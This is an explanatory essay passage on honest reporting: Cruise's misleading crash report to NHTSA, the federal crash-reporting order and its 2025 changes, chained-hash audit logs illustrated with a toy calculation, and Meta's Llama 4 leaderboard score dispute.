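All these duties existed before the crash, yet Cruise's first reports were not honest. Afterwards, the company's lawyers drafted an answer for an all-staff meeting, arguing that the purpose of an NHTSA report was to notify the agency that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the plain words of the form. Cruise failed to meet a clear duty because the person who wrote the report did not know the facts, which others knew.

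NHTSA found the dragging by watching the video it had received that afternoon, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. City officials needed only a working video and one good question to find out. Once several regulators had separate access to the evidence, it was much harder for Cruise to keep the dragging from all of them.

The penalties changed Cruise's conduct. It corrected its report ten days after the suspension and, as part of its settlement with NHTSA, reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. But the fines totaled only about $2.1 million, a small amount for a company of GM's size. The suspension hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer carry passengers in driverless cars in California. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, recalled 950 vehicles and cut its workforce by 24%, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding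 the robotaxi business. An agency that can withdraw permission to operate gives a company a much stronger reason to report honestly than one that can only fine it.

The threat of punishment works better if someone in the company has a reason to check each report before it goes out. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve every report together with a regulatory lawyer. NHTSA could go further and require a named person to confirm that they had watched the video and that the written account matched it. The person who signed would have a strong personal reason to find out what the engineers knew.

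### The federal crash-reporting order

In June 2021, NHTSA imposed the reporting duty through Standing General Order 2021-01. The order applies to companies that make or operate automated driving systems, which drive without human help, and to makers of "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human supervises. A company must report certain crashes if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

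In April 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, effective 16 June. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and no longer have to file the ten-day report. According to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025), a company need not report a crash that another company has already reported, or file a report in a month when it has nothing to report. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes earlier speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether.

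The longer deadline would have made little difference in the Cruise case, since staff knew about the dragging within seven hours. For other crashes it could improve accuracy, because a company can examine its data before it reports. Dropping the ten-day report removes a scheduled chance to correct mistakes, though Cruise did not use it. The drawback of the longer deadline is that NHTSA may learn of a dangerous fault four days later, while the same software is still driving other cars.

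Despite rumours of repeal, the order was still in place in 2026, when NHTSA applied to extend its approval to collect the reports. In its supporting statement, NHTSA estimates that dropping several categories of paperwork saves companies a total of 5,639 hours a year, about the working time of three full-time employees. Mondaq reports that the agency plans to propose a permanent rule to replace the order. No final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

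Reports can also be wrong without dishonesty. NHTSA says on its crash-data page that companies have reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Anyone using these reports to compare the safety of the two kinds of system could have reached the wrong conclusion, even if companies had reported every crash.

### How an audit trail can support honesty

A useful audit trail for a robotaxi should record what the sensors detected, how the software classified it, each command to steer or brake, each action by remote staff, and the software version. It should also record who opened the evidence, who approved each report, and exactly which file staff showed to which official.

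Cruise kept much better records of what the car did than of what its employees saw and disclosed. Exponent could reconstruct the crash to within fractions of a second. But the company's incident database could not show which employees had looked at the photographs of the scene, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which video the DMV had seen. A log of disclosures would have quickly settled the dispute over the video.

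The company should not hold the only copy of the log, because it has the strongest motive to change it. It also has to keep the log long enough for investigations to finish. NHTSA signed its order almost a year after the crash, and the criminal settlement came seven weeks after that. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs from high-risk systems would have expired before either event.

Chained hashes can reveal whether anyone has altered a log. A hash is a short code that a formula computes from a piece of data. In a chained log, the formula also uses the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes every hash after it.

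Three facts from the Cruise crash can serve as entries in a toy version. Each entry's fingerprint comes from adding its number to the previous fingerprint (zero for the first entry), squaring the sum and keeping the last three digits.

| Entry | Number in the log | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 20 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stop, in tenths of a second after impact | 18 | 18² = 324 | 324 |
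| Distance dragged, in feet | 20 | (324 + 20)² = 118,336, so 336 | (324 + 0)² = 104,976, so 976 |
| Final stop, in tenths of a second after impact | 88 | (336 + 88)² = 179,776, so 776 | (976 + 88)² = 1,132,096, so 096 |

Suppose an employee changes the 20 to 0 and leaves the fingerprints alone. Anyone who repeats the calculation will get 976 for the second entry, where the log has 336. If the employee recalculates that fingerprint too, the third will no longer match. If the employee recalculates all of them, nobody could detect the change from the log alone. But if the car had sent the original final fingerprint, 776, to NHTSA on the night of the crash, the agency would see that the altered log ends in 096 instead.

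The agency would not need to hold the log, which protects trade secrets and passengers' privacy. The toy rule is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible fingerprints, so a forger could easily find another number with the same one. A standard formula such as SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and there is no publicly known practical way to find two entries that share one.

A chain shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the company fixed the fingerprint. It can't show that the entries were true. An unaltered log from the Cruise car would still record a side collision, because the software misclassified the crash as one. A chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded.

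Its larger limit is that Cruise's failure was in disclosure. The company had an accurate video, and nobody is known to have altered it. A rule requiring companies to send the video and the log automatically to every regulator concerned, within a day of any crash with an injury, would have addressed that failure more directly. NHTSA already had the video almost an hour before Cruise filed its incomplete report, which is why the omission did not last. Regulators would need staff to watch the videos, but they would no longer depend on what a company chose to mention.

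### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

An AI developer can also mislead people by advertising a genuine score from a different version of its model. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. LMArena runs this website, where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when LMArena tested it.

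Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so the statement was literally true. But like Cruise's clip of the Nissan, it left most of its audience with a false belief about what mattered to them. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

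Later in April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the website's wider practices. They found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the months before Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A company can use this data to tune its models to the voters' tastes.

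Private testing can raise a company's score even if all the versions it tests are equally good. Suppose a company tests 27 such versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true level, an advantage that a company testing only one version doesn't get.

LMArena replied that its policy on private testing was public, that any developer could submit more versions, and that some of the study's figures were wrong. It refused to publish scores for unreleased models because the public could not check them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they identified some private models by asking the models who had made them, which can produce wrong answers. Neither point affects the arithmetic of choosing the best of many scores. Letting every developer submit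 more versions also favours companies that can afford to build 27 of them.

In response to Llama 4, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked model was customised. LMArena then updated its policy to require fair and reproducible evaluations, and added the downloadable version to the ranking. It also promised to revise how it chose which models to show to voters, but it kept private testing. Meta paid no penalty, since a leaderboard cannot fine anyone.

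Hashes would have been more useful here than in the Cruise case. If LMArena had run the model itself and published a hash of the weights beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have found the mismatch the same day. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, LMArena would have to trust the developer to say which version was answering.
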